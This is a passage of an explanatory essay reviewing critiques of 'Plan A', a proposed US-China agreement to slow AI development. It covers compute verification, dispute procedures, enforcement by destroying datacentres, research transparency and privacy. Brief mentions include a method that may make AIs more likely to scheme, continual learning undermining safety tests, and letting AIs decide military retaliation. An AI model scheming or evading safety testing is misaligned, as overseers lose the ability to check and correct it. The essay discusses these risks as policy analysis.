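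That reply works if both governments agree about who is losing, but they might not. American leaders could conclude from the models that they were winning, and Chinese leaders could conclude the same from the factories. Beijing's refusal of American chips in 2026 suggests that it wasn't yet afraid of falling behind.

Another reader complained that Plan A treats China as a single actor, though it separates the American President from Congress and the heads of AI companies. A deal could make Chinese citizens much richer and still weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would decide whether to sign it. Someone else answered that these leaders would lose even more power if the United States won the race, but again this is a good reason to sign only if they expect to lose.

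The American side has the opposite problem, because agreeing to a tie means giving up a large lead, which the President refuses to do in both endings of AI 2027. Forethought saw this as a serious drawback, because if the deal later collapsed, China would be much better placed to win and might end up as a global dictatorship. Kokotajlo answers that an American victory could be dangerous for Americans too, because a president could use a superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, to take over the United States.

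### Who decides what is too dangerous?

Even when both governments know where the chips are, they still have to agree on what to allow on them. In Plan A's example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning while they work. This could be very valuable, but a model that picks up new skills after release would make pre-release safety tests useless. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The President calls Xi, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

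According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, an agreement like this is only half finished. Countries normally sign agreements to reduce the number of things they might fight about, and the World Trade Organization, for instance, has a procedure for settling disputes. Plan A makes each economy vulnerable to the other and then leaves the hardest decisions to whichever country has more leverage. The critic suspected that Plan A's authors had left out such a procedure because no rule would be acceptable to both countries.

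One of the authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt something better. He thought even an improvised arrangement would be better than none. The critic answered that a Chinese or American leader would be trading a vague danger for a definite one, since a rival could cripple the country's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. China might do this to the United States because the American economy depended more on chips.

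The lack of a procedure looks fixable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a commission where each could raise complaints about the other's compliance with their missile agreements. The commission couldn't impose a decision, but the two countries could discuss a dispute there before either withdrew. Plan A could include a similar body, along with rules to apply during a dispute, such as a temporary ban on the disputed method. It would still be unclear whether a country would accept so much vulnerability.

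Many critics think the deal is politically impossible anyway. Mowshowitz compared the situation to January 2020, when nobody would have believed that governments would soon close most businesses and hand out trillions of dollars. But COVID was visibly killing people by the time governments acted, and the attack on Hugging Face in the month Plan A came out has not yet led to a law, let alone a treaty. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who think the danger is exaggerated could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but didn't know who would honour the agreement, since the world had already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

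### Would anyone act on a breach?

If the United States secretly starts building a superintelligence and China finds out, China is supposed to destroy the American datacentres in Mongolia, and the United States is then supposed to destroy the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought identified three problems with this plan.

The most basic problem is that China might have only days, or hours, to notice a burst of AI progress and react. The authors estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI progress about five times as fast once AIs do the research. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a burst that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

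China would also have to destroy the datacentres before the Americans could defend them or copy the new AI elsewhere. It would need to destroy chip factories and robots too, or the United States could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s this would mean wrecking most of both economies.

Even if China could do all this, it might decide not to. Each country keeps some chips in storage, beyond its rival's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal. If both sides destroy the rest in 2040, America's advantage in compute rises from less than two to one back to ten to one. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing a cheater. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it discourages the victim from enforcing the deal. China would destroy the chips only if it feared an uncontrolled AI more than it feared losing.

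The evidence would probably be ambiguous too. Radar can show that missiles are coming, but in the case *Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines, a panel of quarrelsome experts slowly agrees that an AI project might have become dangerous. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls conduct, not technology, the weakest part of the plan, because the people in charge can see the evidence and still explain it away. It proposes a standard of behaviour for them, which might make excuses more embarrassing, but someone would still have to enforce it against a president.

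A reader of the announcement described how slowly governments might react even if no one hid any chips. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use and perhaps a little smarter. The American safety agency has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean datacentre that harms fish. By the time they contact the Indian regulator, several other companies have copied the method. A month later there are signs that it may make AIs more likely to scheme, but the agency takes another month to call the President, who is busy with other matters. To get the method withdrawn, he has to show other leaders that he would go to war over a test score. They reach an agreement long after the method has spread.

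The same reader preferred to dismantle the chip factories and the machines that supply them, because governments are better at controlling physical objects than at controlling research. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter more in a world with few other chips.

Davidson suggested instead holding back the number of chips at first and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but destroying valuable ones would be very hard. The authors prefer to add chips because a large model that reasons in readable English is easier to check than a small, efficient one that doesn't. Davidson accepted that this was a big advantage and wasn't sure who was right.

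He also proposed that highly reliable AIs, rather than people, decide when to retaliate, and bomb the datacentres as soon as they detect a violation. This would make the threat believable but bring back something very like Consensus-1, years before the authors expect anyone to have an AI that deserves such trust.

### Publishing the research

The deal would require AI companies to publish their training code and research results, which the authors call total research transparency. Anyone could then look for dangerous methods or secret loyalties, and regulators would have to justify their decisions to people who had seen the same evidence. Companies wouldn't publish the weights of their best models, because terrorists could remove the safeguards and a hidden project could use the models for research.

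Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that companies wouldn't invent much if they had to give their inventions away. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project agreed and called this an advantage. Governments can destroy chips if the deal fails, but they can't make people forget an algorithm, so the authors want fewer new algorithms.

Publication might not slow research that much. Academics publish for prestige, and companies that let their staff do the same might find it easier to hire good researchers. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found this argument compelling when a podcast host made it, and accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulators.

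Another commenter wanted the reverse policy, which would restrict research to people with security clearances and put Chinese and American officials in each other's labs. This would keep discoveries away from terrorists and small hidden projects. But if those researchers found a way to build a superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know it, and each could secretly use it. The commenter pointed out that publishing the discovery would be worse, because then everyone could use it.

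Outsiders might also learn less from the published material than the authors hope. Most of the training data would go into a closed database that only AI auditors could search. One researcher said he would rather have a model's weights than its code and data, because today's tools for detecting misbehaviour mostly work on weights.

Thomas Larsen, another of the authors, wrote that Plan A could work with less transparency than this. That would make the plan easier for companies to accept, but it would also weaken China's reason to sign, since Chinese companies would rely on published research to catch up.

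The monitoring also raises a privacy concern. *Is it Actually a Deal?* says that Plan A guarantees full privacy on only 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide but allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without that guarantee. Governments could therefore watch almost everything people did with AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that the deal would still work with a much larger private share. The AI Futures Project also argued that the US government can already look inside American datacentres, and that Plan A would at least let the public see more of what the government sees. Alexander responded at greater length to the claim that the plan is dystopian in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

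### Starting with American rules

By his interview in late July, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order and thought the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. One rule he suggested would make companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and leave only 20% for research. He argued that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which depend heavily on American advances.

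This would avoid the need to negotiate everything at once, and would show Beijing that Washington was serious. It is also similar to OpenBrain's slowdown, which lets DeepCent catch up. By the time of the slowdown, China has AIs that can do research on their own, so it no longer needs to copy anyone. Kokotajlo's approach is more likely to work if the United States starts before China reaches that point.
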